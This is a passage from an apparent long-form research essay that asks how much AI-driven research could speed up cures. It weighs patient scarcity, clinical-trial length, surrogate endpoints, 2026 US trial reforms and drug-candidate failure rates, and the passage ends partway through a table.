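He doesn't claim to know which case holds. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little from history about what happens when researchers are abundant. He suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task for a fixed period, and see at what size the additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a milder version of this concern: AI researchers might first take on the tasks that divide up easily, so each further increase in their numbers would help less.

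Trammell sees two obstacles to doing AI research in parallel. Experiments have what he calls serial depth, because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers in large groups also have to learn from each other and avoid redundant work. Drug development has both obstacles, but the second is easier to overcome when teams work on different diseases, because they have less reason to duplicate each other's work or to coordinate. A million AI researchers might get in each other's way if they all worked on a single disease, but if they were spread evenly over 10,000 diseases, there would be only 100 on each.

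A goal with many distinct problems can therefore make use of more thinking than a goal with just one, which suggests that variety does not only slow research down. But Trammell notes that copies of the same AI currently share the same biases, so an AI that misjudges a kind of evidence may repeat the mistake in thousands of projects, even when separate teams work on them.

Variety does not reduce serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each disease still needs its own sequence of experiments and trials, and every step requires patients, staff and equipment.

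### What the projects compete for

Patients are the hardest of these to share. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023) reports that a Phase 2 trial needs 25 to 100 people with the disease and a Phase 3 trial usually needs several hundred. Mondo lists about 700 reported cases worldwide of fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a disease in which muscles and other soft tissues gradually turn to bone. Two trials of 300 people each would need nearly all of these patients, including young children and people too ill to travel. Researchers would almost certainly have to run the trials one after the other or make them much smaller.

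Most rare diseases are rarer than one in a million. A disease with that frequency would have about 340 patients in the United States. If one in ten joined a trial, there would be 34 volunteers, which is enough for one small Phase 2 study. Suppose a study takes two years and AI has designed ten promising drugs for the disease. Testing them one at a time would take up to 20 years. Designing a hundred more drugs would not shorten that time unless AI could also tell which ones were worth testing.

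Common diseases have many more patients than rare ones, but also many more companies recruiting them for trials. Dividing a cancer into molecular subtypes makes recruitment harder, because a drug aimed at one mutation needs patients whose tumors have it. Trials compete for patients mostly within a disease, since a trial for a muscle disease doesn't recruit people with leukemia. A shortage of patients therefore limits how many drugs researchers can test against one disease, but it doesn't stop them from working on many diseases at once.

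Projects on unrelated diseases can compete for money, trial sites and trained staff. *Preparing for Patient-Customized N-of-1 Antisense Oligonucleotide Therapy to Treat Rare Diseases* lists funding as a major hurdle for rare diseases, along with the small amount of data on each. The available money tends to go to some fields more than others. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* found that cancer drugs made up 43% of US orphan approvals from 2011 to 2023, while drugs for neurological and autoimmune diseases together made up 17%.

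Vasan and colleagues collected the records of 356,403 drug trials registered between 1975 and 2020 to see how developers distribute their efforts across targets. Over 96% of the trials focused on targets that someone had already tested. Together, the drugs in these trials acted on only 12% of human proteins. The team classes 10,648 proteins as druggable, meaning that a drug could plausibly act on them. At the recent pace, testing them all would take 170 years.

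The 96% figure exaggerates the lack of new ideas. A target is new only in its first trial, and a good first result ought to lead to many more trials. Half the trials tested only approved drugs, often for a new use. The analysis also counts proteins that a drug affects indirectly. A handful of proteins that break down or transport drugs were involved in 66% of the trials, although Vasan and colleagues say their results hold when they count only intended targets. Their figures for new drugs are a better measure of new ideas. From 2011 to 2020, 339 new drugs entered trials, compared with 768 during the Human Genome Project (1990 to 2001). Only 88 of the 339 had a new target.

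In a commentary on the study, Rinesi explains that companies behave this way because trials are very expensive, so it is safer to choose a target that has already worked somewhat, or at least has not killed anyone. This is sensible for each company, but he considers it a disaster for humanity as a whole. A lack of trials is therefore not the only reason so many diseases go without treatment, since part of the existing capacity goes to problems that many others are already working on.

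Approvals and staffing also limit how quickly laboratories can work. Blekhman notes that a project may need ethical approval for studies on people or animals, biosafety approval for pathogens, and legal agreements between universities before they can exchange data or materials. Each can take months. AI could prepare the applications quickly, but if there were many more projects, the same committees and lawyers would have many more applications to handle. Training a scientist to work independently takes years, so universities can't quickly expand the workforce either. Robots could eventually do much of the bench work, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, where people constantly make small decisions based on faint signals.

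If the 200 problems share only 20 teams, solving them all without AI takes about 126 years, instead of 59 when every problem has its own team. If AI makes 160 of the problems ten times as fast and the teams start with the 40 slow ones, they finish in about 46 years. The speedup is 2.7, twice what it was when every problem had its own team. It is larger because each of the 160 faster problems occupies a team for one year instead of ten, which leaves more time for the others.

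AI has this effect only if it reduces the need for whatever is scarce. When full clinics limit progress, as in the earlier example with 100 diseases, faster thinking does not raise the rate of cures.

### When the slowest areas matter most

If we measure progress by counting solved problems, we assume that a cure for one disease makes up for the lack of a cure for another. Jones argues that the value of progress often doesn't add up that way. In his model, tasks within a research project can be bottlenecks, and he expects a second set of bottlenecks when society combines the results of different fields. He calls this "double averaging down."

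Suppose half the tasks in a field become infinitely productive. If the tasks combine by a harmonic mean, which Jones considers typical, progress in that field doubles. Now suppose this happens in half of all fields and the others stay the same. If the fields also combine by a harmonic mean, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/1), or about 1.3, even though a quarter of all tasks are now infinitely productive.

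The average speedup across the 200 problems depends on which mean is used. Four fifths of the problems speed up tenfold and the rest don't speed up at all, so the arithmetic mean is 8.2 and the harmonic mean is 3.6. The arithmetic mean equals the factor by which the initial rate of solutions increases. If the goal is worthless until every part is complete, only the slowest part matters.

Jones (2026) thinks health resembles an economy with bottlenecks, because people depend on many organs and the failure of any one can kill them. In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, he said our health "is not the average of how healthy our organs are." He argues that to extend life greatly, researchers would have to overcome cancer, heart disease, stroke, dementia, diabetes and chronic lung disease, among others.

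Demographers can check this idea with life tables, which show the risk of dying at each age. They remove one cause of death from the table and calculate how much longer people would live on average. A rough version needs only two facts. In adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. In the United States, cancer causes about a fifth of deaths. Suppose, for simplicity, that it causes a fifth of deaths at every age. Curing it would reduce everyone's risk of dying by 20%, which is the same as making everyone about 2.6 years younger. Life expectancy would therefore rise by about 2.6 years:

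8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6 years

The gain is small because people who don't die of cancer can still die of other causes, and that risk rises with age. The real figure would be somewhat different because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than among the very old.

Cancer and heart disease each cause roughly a fifth of deaths, so curing either one alone would add about 2.6 years to life expectancy. Curing both would add 5.9 years, more than the two gains added together, because each cure lets more people survive to benefit from the other. If researchers cured everything except cancer, life expectancy would rise by about 19 years, and cancer would cause every remaining death.

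The same reasoning leads back to the harmonic mean, because a person's total risk of dying at any age is the sum of the risks from each cause. If medicine made the causes behind 80% of deaths ten times rarer and left the rest alone, the total risk would fall to 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of what it was. This is a reduction by a factor of about 3.6, the weighted harmonic mean of 10 and 1. So for the risk of death, Jones's assumption follows from how risks add up and is more than an analogy.

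But life expectancy is only one way to value a cure, and it understates the importance of curing cancer. The 2.6 years are an average over everyone, including the four fifths of people who would have died of something else. Those who would have died of cancer gain about 13 years each. A cure for a fatal childhood disease could give a child 70 more years yet hardly change the national average. The calculation also assumes that each cure removes a single cause of death. A treatment that slowed ageing might reduce deaths from many causes at once.

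### Moving effort to the problems that speed up most

Bottlenecks are much weaker when solving any one of several problems is enough. Suppose either of two approaches could cure the same disease, and each would take 10 years on average, with exponential times as before. Trying both at once produces a cure in 5 years on average. If AI makes one approach ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other, the average falls to 11 months, because nobody has to wait for the slow approach. Automated research therefore benefits from variety in the routes to a goal, even though a large number of different goals may slow it down.

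Whether progress on one disease can substitute for progress on another depends on what people want. A foundation that tries to prevent as much illness as possible with a fixed budget can move its money to the diseases where AI helps most. Suppose it divides the budget equally between two diseases, and AI makes research on one of them 20 times as productive. If the foundation keeps the equal split, its total progress is 10.5 times as fast as before. If it moves everything to the faster disease, progress could be 20 times as fast, or about 17 times with the diminishing returns implied by a λ of 3/4.

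A cure for one disease would not help people with the other, and the foundation has just stopped looking for a cure for theirs. If the goal is to cure every disease, moving effort to the fast problems makes sense only for a while.

Later the teams can move in the other direction. Take the 200 problems again, with a team for each, and suppose that once half of them are solved, the free teams join the others and double their speed. The list then takes about 33 years instead of 59 without AI, and about 22 years instead of 43 with it. Moving people helps a lot with or without AI, so the speedup from AI only rises from 1.4 to 1.5. The result depends on the assumption that extra teams can at most double the speed. Even doubling would be optimistic if most of the remaining time were spent waiting for patients to respond, but many more teams might help if it were spent thinking.

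People also don't move between fields easily. In his talk, Jones described research on what he calls the pivot penalty. The further scientists and inventors move from their previous work, the less influential their new work tends to be, and the penalty has grown since the 1970s. He attributes it to the growing amount a specialist has to know. AI systems that have read the literature of every field may avoid much of this penalty, so they could make it easier to shift thinking from one disease to another, but they wouldn't make it easier to move clinics and patients.

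AI could also help decide where the effort should go. Vasan and colleagues simulated drug developers who usually choose untested proteins that interact with ones already tested, instead of returning to familiar targets. The simulated developers tested 4,055 targets, compared with 1,121 under a strategy like the present one. The simulation doesn't measure cures, and new targets may well fail more often. But the strategy needs no additional trials, only different choices about what to test, and AI can speed up those choices more than any other part of the work.

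## Why do clinical trials take years, and what would shorten them?

Whatever disease researchers work on, they eventually have to test treatments in people. This is usually the longest part of drug development, and AI has not yet shortened it. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. (IQVIA sells data to drug companies and runs trials for them.) Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, so the 2025 figure reverses that improvement. IQVIA (2026) finds signs of AI's effect in smaller companies' success rates, but not in the industry's overall speed.

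Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little, which would mean better drugs could have much faster trials. Teslo thinks most of the delay would remain even if the drugs were excellent. Who is right depends on what takes up the ten years.

### Where the years go

No single phase accounts for most of the time. For 2011 to 2020, the trade group BIO reported averages of 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2, 3.3 in Phase 3 and 1.3 in regulatory review, or 10.5 years in total. Other totals are somewhat shorter because they count different drugs or use different start and end points. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites an average of 89.8 months (about 7.5 years) for trials in 2014 to 2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013.

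Each phase has several kinds of delay, and some begin before any patient has taken the drug. In the United States, a company can ask the FDA for a meeting before it applies to start human trials. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department (HHS), reports an average of 380 days between that request and the application. The FDA causes only part of this delay, since companies wait up to 60 days for the meeting and spend much of the remaining time on laboratory tests and manufacturing data. Companies often don't know how much evidence the FDA wants, so they do more of this work than necessary.

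The FDA then has 30 days to object to the trial. Ethics review and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient joins. In a trial with dozens of hospitals, each may have its own ethics committee review the same document and its own lawyers negotiate the budget. Companies also change their plans partway through, and 45% of these changes are at least somewhat avoidable, according to a study that HHS cites.

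Recruitment takes longer still. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that the median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its patients in 2025. A drug that went through three such trials in a row would spend four years on recruitment alone. Cancer trials are especially slow to fill. They recruited faster in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, but they also made up a larger share of all trials, which offset the gain.

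Trials take years partly because many willing patients never enroll. HHS cites a finding that fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% would be willing to. Many live far from a trial site or fail to meet strict entry criteria, and busy doctors have little incentive to refer them.

After a patient joins, researchers have to wait for the endpoint, the outcome the trial measures. This wait varies more between diseases than any other part of the process. The table gives typical figures for large trials.

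| Condition | Usual endpoint | Wait for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Acute bacterial infection | Symptoms clear up | A few weeks |
| Depression | Symptom score | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Type 2 diabetes | Average blood sugar | About 6 months |
| Early Alzheimer's disease | Memory and daily functioning | About 18 months |
| Osteoporosis | Broken bones | 3 to 5 years |
| Ageing | Death or lasting ill health | Decades |

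A trial program takes at least as long as the wait for its endpoint. Even when that wait is short, the program can still be slow, because recruitment and paperwork take time for every disease.

Faster regulatory review would do little to shorten a drug program. OpenAI reports that the FDA's average review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Since 9.9 months is less than a tenth of a ten-year program, even an instantaneous review would speed up the program by a factor of only about 1.1.

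Finally, there are gaps between trials when nobody is testing the drug. The company has to analyse the last trial, decide whether to continue, agree the next design with regulators and often raise more money. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute.

### Would better drugs have shorter trials?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves. The average new cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects. To find out whether such a drug does more good than harm, researchers need a very large trial, and regulators then face a difficult decision. When a drug works extremely well, the trial can be smaller and the decision easier. Amodei thinks such a drug could go through the whole process in about a year.

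The statistics behind this are fairly simple. Patients vary, so a treated group may do better than an untreated one by luck. Trial designers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when the drug does nothing. They also want a good chance of detecting a real benefit, typically 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of patients they need then depends on the effect size. One common measure is the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. Each group needs roughly

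n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

patients, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With an effect of 0.2, the average treated patient does better than about 58% of untreated patients, and the trial needs about 390 people in each group. With an effect of 0.8, the average treated patient does better than 79% of them, and 25 people per group are enough. Because the effect is squared, a drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth as many patients.

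In a survival trial, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. The hazard ratio, HR, is the treated group's risk of dying at any moment divided by the untreated group's risk. With two equal groups, the trial needs about 31.4 / (ln HR)² deaths, which is about 630 deaths for a hazard ratio of 0.8, 250 for 0.7 and 65 for 0.5. If half of untreated patients die within a year and the risk stays constant, a ratio of 0.8 extends median survival from 12 months to 15, the sort of benefit Amodei has in mind when he says that most drugs barely work. A ratio of 0.5 extends it to 24 months.

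Amodei is right that stronger drugs need much smaller trials, but a trial with a sixteenth as many patients takes more than a sixteenth as long. If 20 patients join each month, the smaller trial finishes enrolling sooner, but each patient still has to be in the trial for the same fixed time before researchers can measure the result.

| Wait for each patient | Trial length, effect of 0.2 | Trial length, effect of 0.8 | Speedup |
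|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 months | 3.5 months | 11 |
| 1 year | 51 months | 14.5 months | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 99 months | 62.5 months | 1.6 |

The stronger drug reduces recruitment from 39 months to 2.5 in every row. It doesn't shorten the wait for the endpoint, so a trial with a five-year endpoint still takes more than five years. Amdahl's law applies here too, because only recruitment gets faster.

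The survival trial behaves similarly. Suppose 20 patients join each month and median survival without treatment is one year. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, the trial takes about 49 months to reach the 630 deaths it needs. With a ratio of 0.5, it needs 65 deaths and takes about 14 months. The second trial needs about a tenth as many deaths but is only 3.6 times as fast, partly because patients die more slowly when the drug works better. For a cancer with a median survival of five years, the trials would take roughly 90 and 29 months.

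The calculation may still understate the advantage of a very strong drug, because researchers can sometimes judge such a drug by an earlier outcome. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, a therapy made from a patient's own immune cells, for certain children and young adults with leukemia. The main evidence was a trial of 63 patients without a control group, in which 83% went into remission within three months. Hardly any of them would have recovered otherwise, so researchers didn't need hundreds of patients to be confident that the therapy worked. This supports Amodei's argument, but approval still came five years after doctors first gave the therapy to a child in 2012.

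### What a better drug doesn't change

Amodei speculated in an interview that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. In an article responding to the interview, Teslo argues that Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may raise the chance that a drug works, but a better-designed drug doesn't make a hospital enrol patients faster.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of women after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, which suggests that reliable predictions aren't enough to make trials easy.

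She attributes the length of fracture-prevention trials to their endpoint, a broken bone. Few people break a bone in any given year, even among those at high risk, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

The trials are so large because most participants never break a bone. As a rough calculation, suppose 2% of untreated patients would have a certain kind of fracture within three years, and a new drug halves the risk. Researchers need about 65 fractures to establish this, just as they needed about 65 deaths in the survival trial. With an average risk of 1.5% across the two groups, they have to follow about 4,300 people for three years. If the drug reduced the risk by only a fifth, they would need about 35,000 people, so a stronger drug makes these trials much smaller too.

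Osteoporosis shows that a trial can be slow and expensive even when everyone expects the drug to succeed. It doesn't show that a drug with an enormous effect would be slow to test, because new osteoporosis drugs have to improve on treatments that already work fairly well. The existing treatments are also cheap, which may have discouraged investors as much as the cost of trials has.

Safety is another reason to keep trials large. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one of every 1,000 people, a trial that treats 25 has a 2.5% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. A bigger benefit does not reduce this number, although it may persuade patients and regulators to accept more uncertainty about harm. People with a fatal leukemia may reasonably accept a therapy that only 63 others have tried, but healthy people deciding whether to take a pill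 for the rest of their lives would want more evidence. In 2024 the FDA required Kymriah and similar therapies to carry a warning that they may, in rare cases, cause new cancers of the immune system.

Teslo also objects to the idea that trials could become a formality once AI can predict their results. Predictions that good would require a lot of data from people, because results in animals often don't carry over. Researchers learn how a drug behaves in the human body in early trials, so AI needs data from those trials before it can make them less necessary. If early trials remain slow, AI's predictions will improve slowly too.

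Amodei and Teslo disagree less than it appears. Amodei wants trials to have less bureaucracy, and Teslo acknowledges in her footnotes that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. They mostly differ about which diseases are typical. Amodei's view fits a disease that progresses quickly and that a drug could affect dramatically, while Teslo's fits chronic diseases, where the harm takes years to appear and existing treatments already prevent some of it.

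### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Amodei's strongest example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. These were emergency authorisations, which require less evidence than full approval. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021.

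COVID-19 vaccine developers saved much of the time by running steps in parallel. Companies continued animal studies while the first volunteers were receiving doses. Pfizer and BioNTech combined several phases into one continuous trial, so they didn't have to set up a new study after each phase. Manufacturers produced millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments had promised to buy doses or had paid for some of the development, so companies took less of the financial risk of working this way. The FDA decided on Pfizer's request for emergency authorization in three weeks.

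Both companies still tested in people, but they skipped most of the usual waiting between trials. The FDA also asked for much shorter follow-up. At least half the participants had to be two months past their final dose before it would consider emergency authorisation, whereas full approval required about six months.

COVID-19 cases, the trial's endpoint, also accumulated unusually quickly. Pfizer's large trial began in late July, and by mid-November about 44,000 people had joined. Under 1% of the placebo group had developed COVID-19, but the group was so large that this was enough for a decisive analysis, with 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If the disease had been ten times rarer, researchers would have seen about 17 cases in the same period, too few to estimate precisely how well the vaccine worked.

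Recruitment was easy for a similar reason. Almost any healthy adult could volunteer, and the trial enrolled more people in four months than most drug programs do in a decade. A company testing a drug for a rare cancer can't recruit that quickly, however much it spends.

The vaccines support Amodei's claim that a large effect and enough urgency can remove years of delay. But they had several advantages at once, so this case doesn't show how fast a trial would be with only a large effect. They also depended on years of earlier work on mRNA and related viruses.

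Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the vaccines after about two months. The large trials had not begun by then, so regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels in a small number of volunteers, or on trials that deliberately infected people. In hindsight, early approval would have saved many lives. But at the time, nobody knew what level of antibodies was protective, and a vaccine that looked just as good in the laboratory might have failed. Even the large trials were too small to detect a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, which doctors identified only after millions of people had received the vaccines.

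### Measuring something sooner

When the outcome that matters takes too long to appear, researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for it. This is the most direct way to shorten trials for slow diseases, but it works only if changing what is measured reliably changes the outcome.

HIV is the classic success for surrogate endpoints. Without treatment, an infected person usually takes around ten years to develop AIDS, so a trial that waited for AIDS or death could be very long. In the 1990s, researchers found that drugs which kept the amount of virus in the blood low also prevented illness and death. Regulators came to accept the amount of virus after 24 or 48 weeks as the main endpoint. The surrogate worked because the virus causes the disease, and the drugs help patients by suppressing it.

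In heart disease, drugs that improved a surrogate, the number of extra heartbeats, increased deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

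A surrogate can be reliable for one kind of drug and misleading for another. Bone density predicts fractures well for several osteoporosis drugs. But in a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride made women's bones denser without making them stronger. Their spinal bone density rose by about 35% without a clear reduction in spinal fractures, and they had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as the control group. A surrogate may also mislead for an AI-designed drug that works in a new way, because results from earlier drugs don't establish whether it is reliable for the new one.

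Surrogates affect where companies invest as well as how long trials last. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA relied on surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but about half in solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumors in other ways too, so faster trials may not explain the whole gap.

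AI could search past trials for surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that predict later outcomes. But the data is often hard to get because rival companies hold the results of different trials. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint, and attributes the delay to scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. Any company can use a surrogate once it has been accepted, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work.

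The variety of diseases matters here too, because researchers have to establish a surrogate separately for each disease, or at least each family of diseases. Viral load, for example, can't stand in for memory loss. But once researchers have established a surrogate, they can use it for many drugs against that disease, so the second drug may reach patients much faster than the first.

### What regulators are changing

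US regulators announced an unusual number of trial reforms in 2026, partly because they fear losing early research to China and Australia. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. HHS reports that trials there begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan.

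Several of the reforms aim to shorten the time before a trial enrolls its first patient. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. From 15 September to 30 October, the FDA (2026) accepted applications for a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their trial applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The acting commissioner reported significant public interest in the pilot (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*). The FDA is also considering a rule that would require all the hospitals in a trial to rely on a single ethics committee.

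Other changes affect later trials. The FDA used to expect two convincing trials before approving most drugs, but BioSpace's *HHS Debuts Unprecedented Initiative to Restore American Leadership in Clinical Trials* reports that the agency officially switched to one in February. Under draft guidance issued in June, the single trial still needs supporting evidence. Dropping the second trial could save a lot of money and require far fewer patients. It would save less time, because companies often run the two trials at the same time.

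The FDA is also testing faster reporting. Normally, hospitals send data to the drug company, which analyses it and later sends the results to the agency. HHS's *FDA Announces Major Steps to Implement Real-Time Clinical Trials*, from April, describes two trials that report safety signals and endpoints to the FDA as they occur. The firm that provides the software expects reporting to take days instead of months. Faster reporting would shorten analysis and might reveal a dangerous side effect earlier, but it would not make patients respond to the drug any faster.

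The most ambitious program is SURPASS, which the health department's research agency, ARPA-H, launched on 30 September. Owens (2026) reports in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* that it will fund teams for five years to test real drugs in redesigned trials. One aim is to remove the boundaries between phases. Researchers would keep adding patients to the same study instead of finishing a Phase 2 trial and then planning a Phase 3. They would drop doses that do badly and expand the groups that do well.

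If researchers want to check a trial's results before it ends, they have to set the rules in advance. If they check five times and declare success the first time the results pass the usual 5% threshold, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. Designers therefore use stricter thresholds for the early checks. AI can simulate thousands of versions of a trial to find good rules, so this is one area where automated research could save a lot of time.

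The program's manager told Owens that she saw no reason not to aim to cut costs tenfold and the timeline by half or more, though she said the likely savings were hard to quantify. Halving the timeline would be a speedup of 2, a far bigger change than any in IQVIA's recent figures, but it is a target, and the funded trials have yet to produce results. OpenAI cites a more modest estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by over 20%, a speedup of more than 1.25.

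### Biology, administration and money

The delays have different causes, and most of them have more than one.

| Part of the process | Main causes of delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to test in people | Administrative, partly biological | Clearer requirements, fewer animal studies |
| Ethics review and contracts | Administrative | One committee per trial, standard contracts |
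| Recruitment | All three | Larger effects, more sites, broader entry criteria |
| Waiting for the endpoint | Biological | Reliable surrogates, drugs that act sooner |
| Analysis and regulatory review | Administrative | Real-time data, review in stages |
| Gaps between trials | Money and administrative | Continuous trials, funding agreed in advance |

With more money, companies can open more trial sites and prepare for the next trial before the current one ends, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. Most companies can't afford to do this for a drug that will probably fail. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a post in an investor's newsletter called The Century of Biology, cites an estimate that 68% of companies' direct spending on drug development goes to human trials and 7% to the laboratory and animal work before them. It also quotes George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, as saying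 that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000.

At $500,000 per patient, a trial with 780 patients costs $390 million, and one with 50 patients costs $25 million. So stronger drugs, which need fewer patients to test, might increase the number of diseases companies can afford to work on more than they reduce the time each one takes. A large drug company told Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, that it already had more good drugs than it could pay to develop. More candidates from AI would not help that company unless they were cheaper to test or much better than the ones it had.

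The endpoint matters most to a trial's length once the other delays start to shrink. Suppose a ten-year program spends four years on recruitment, three on set-up, analysis and gaps, two waiting for patients' results and one in regulatory review. These are round numbers for illustration, because the published figures don't divide the total this way. If stronger drugs and more sites cut recruitment to one year, and reforms cut set-up, analysis and gaps to one year and review to six months, the program takes 4.5 years, a speedup of 2.2. The wait for results still takes two years and is now the longest stage.

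If patients' results arrived within weeks, the same changes would shorten the program from about eight years to two and a half, a speedup of 3.2. If the results took five years, the changes would shorten the program from thirteen years to seven and a half, a speedup of 1.7. The program could finish in Amodei's one year only if the drug had a very large effect, the endpoint appeared within months, and funders and regulators were willing to prepare each step before the previous one finished.

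## Why do most drug candidates fail, and could better reasoning prevent it?

A successful drug takes ten years of clinical development. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, and researchers then have to try another molecule or another target. The time needed to cure a disease therefore depends on how many candidates fail as well as how long each trial lasts. Researchers who reason well enough might be able to tell that a trial isn't worth starting, though thinking faster does little to shorten the trials they run.

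### How many candidates succeed

According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from Citeline, 47% of drug programs passed Phase 1 between 2014 and 2023, 28% passed Phase 2 and 55% passed Phase 3. Regulators eventually approved 92% of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval.

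Older estimates of the success rate are higher. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* gives Citeline's figure from 2014 as 10.4%, and *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites 9.6% for 2006 to 2015. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) analysed over 400,000 trial records on 21,143 compounds from 2000 to 2015 and estimated 13.8%, about twice the newest figure.

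Part of the gap comes from how success rates are calculated. If a company tests one drug against three diseases and wins approval for one of them, the success rate is 100% per drug but 33% per program. Databases are also missing some trials. When Wong and colleagues found a drug in Phase 3 with no record of a Phase 2 trial, they assumed it had passed Phase 2, which gives a higher success rate than counting only the recorded steps. They also warn that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from databases that the industry curates.

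Some of the decline is probably real. Norstella reports that Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in the latest three-year period, partly because companies now use early biological measurements to abandon weak drugs before paying for larger trials. That can't be the whole explanation, because sending fewer weak drugs to later phases should have raised success rates there, and those fell too. Norstella also points to harder diseases and crowded markets, where a company may drop a drug that works because a rival has a better one. However, IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) reports that success rates recovered from historic lows to their highest level since 2018. The two reports can both be right, because one good year has little effect on a ten-year average.

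The differences between diseases are larger than the differences between estimates. The table uses figures from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which covers 2000 to 2018. Costs are in millions of 2018 dollars and exclude the cost of capital.

| Disease area | Chance of approval | Cost of one successful drug | Cost including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
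| Blood disorders | 17.8% | 153 | 382 |
| Infections | 15.5% | 109 | 251 |
| Hormonal disorders | 11.1% | 181 | 492 |
| Heart and circulation | 7.1% | 154 | 519 |
| Brain and nervous system | 6.7% | 113 | 464 |
| Cancer | 4.1% | 85 | 596 |
| All areas | 8.5% | 173 | 516 |

A successful cancer drug costs about half as much to develop as the average drug, but including the cost of failures multiplies that figure by seven. At the estimated success rates, companies would have to start about 24 cancer drugs for each approval, compared with six drugs for blood disorders. These estimates are rough, and the true success rate for cancer drugs could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 8.6%, so cancer may not be harder to develop drugs for than heart disease.

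Most drug candidates that fail do so for biological reasons. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published studies going back to 1963 and attributed 77% of failures to causes such as safety, lack of benefit, and how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug. They found that about 80% to 91% of candidates failed throughout the six decades. They blame the limits of animal tests, though several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing and one works for Emulate, which sells an alternative. A biological failure can also come from a wrong dose or a badly designed trial. The pharmaceutical analyst Richard Harrison found that 52% of Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures from 2013 to 2015 were for lack of benefit and 24% were for safety.

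### What fewer failures would be worth

Suppose 50% of candidates pass Phase 1, 30% pass Phase 2, 60% pass Phase 3 and 90% pass review. The chance of approval is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 8%. AI could double the number of approved drugs by supplying twice as many candidates of the same quality, or by improving the candidates so that twice as many pass Phase 2.

| | Starting point | Twice as many candidates | Phase 2 success doubled |
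|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Drugs in Phase 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Drugs in Phase 3 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
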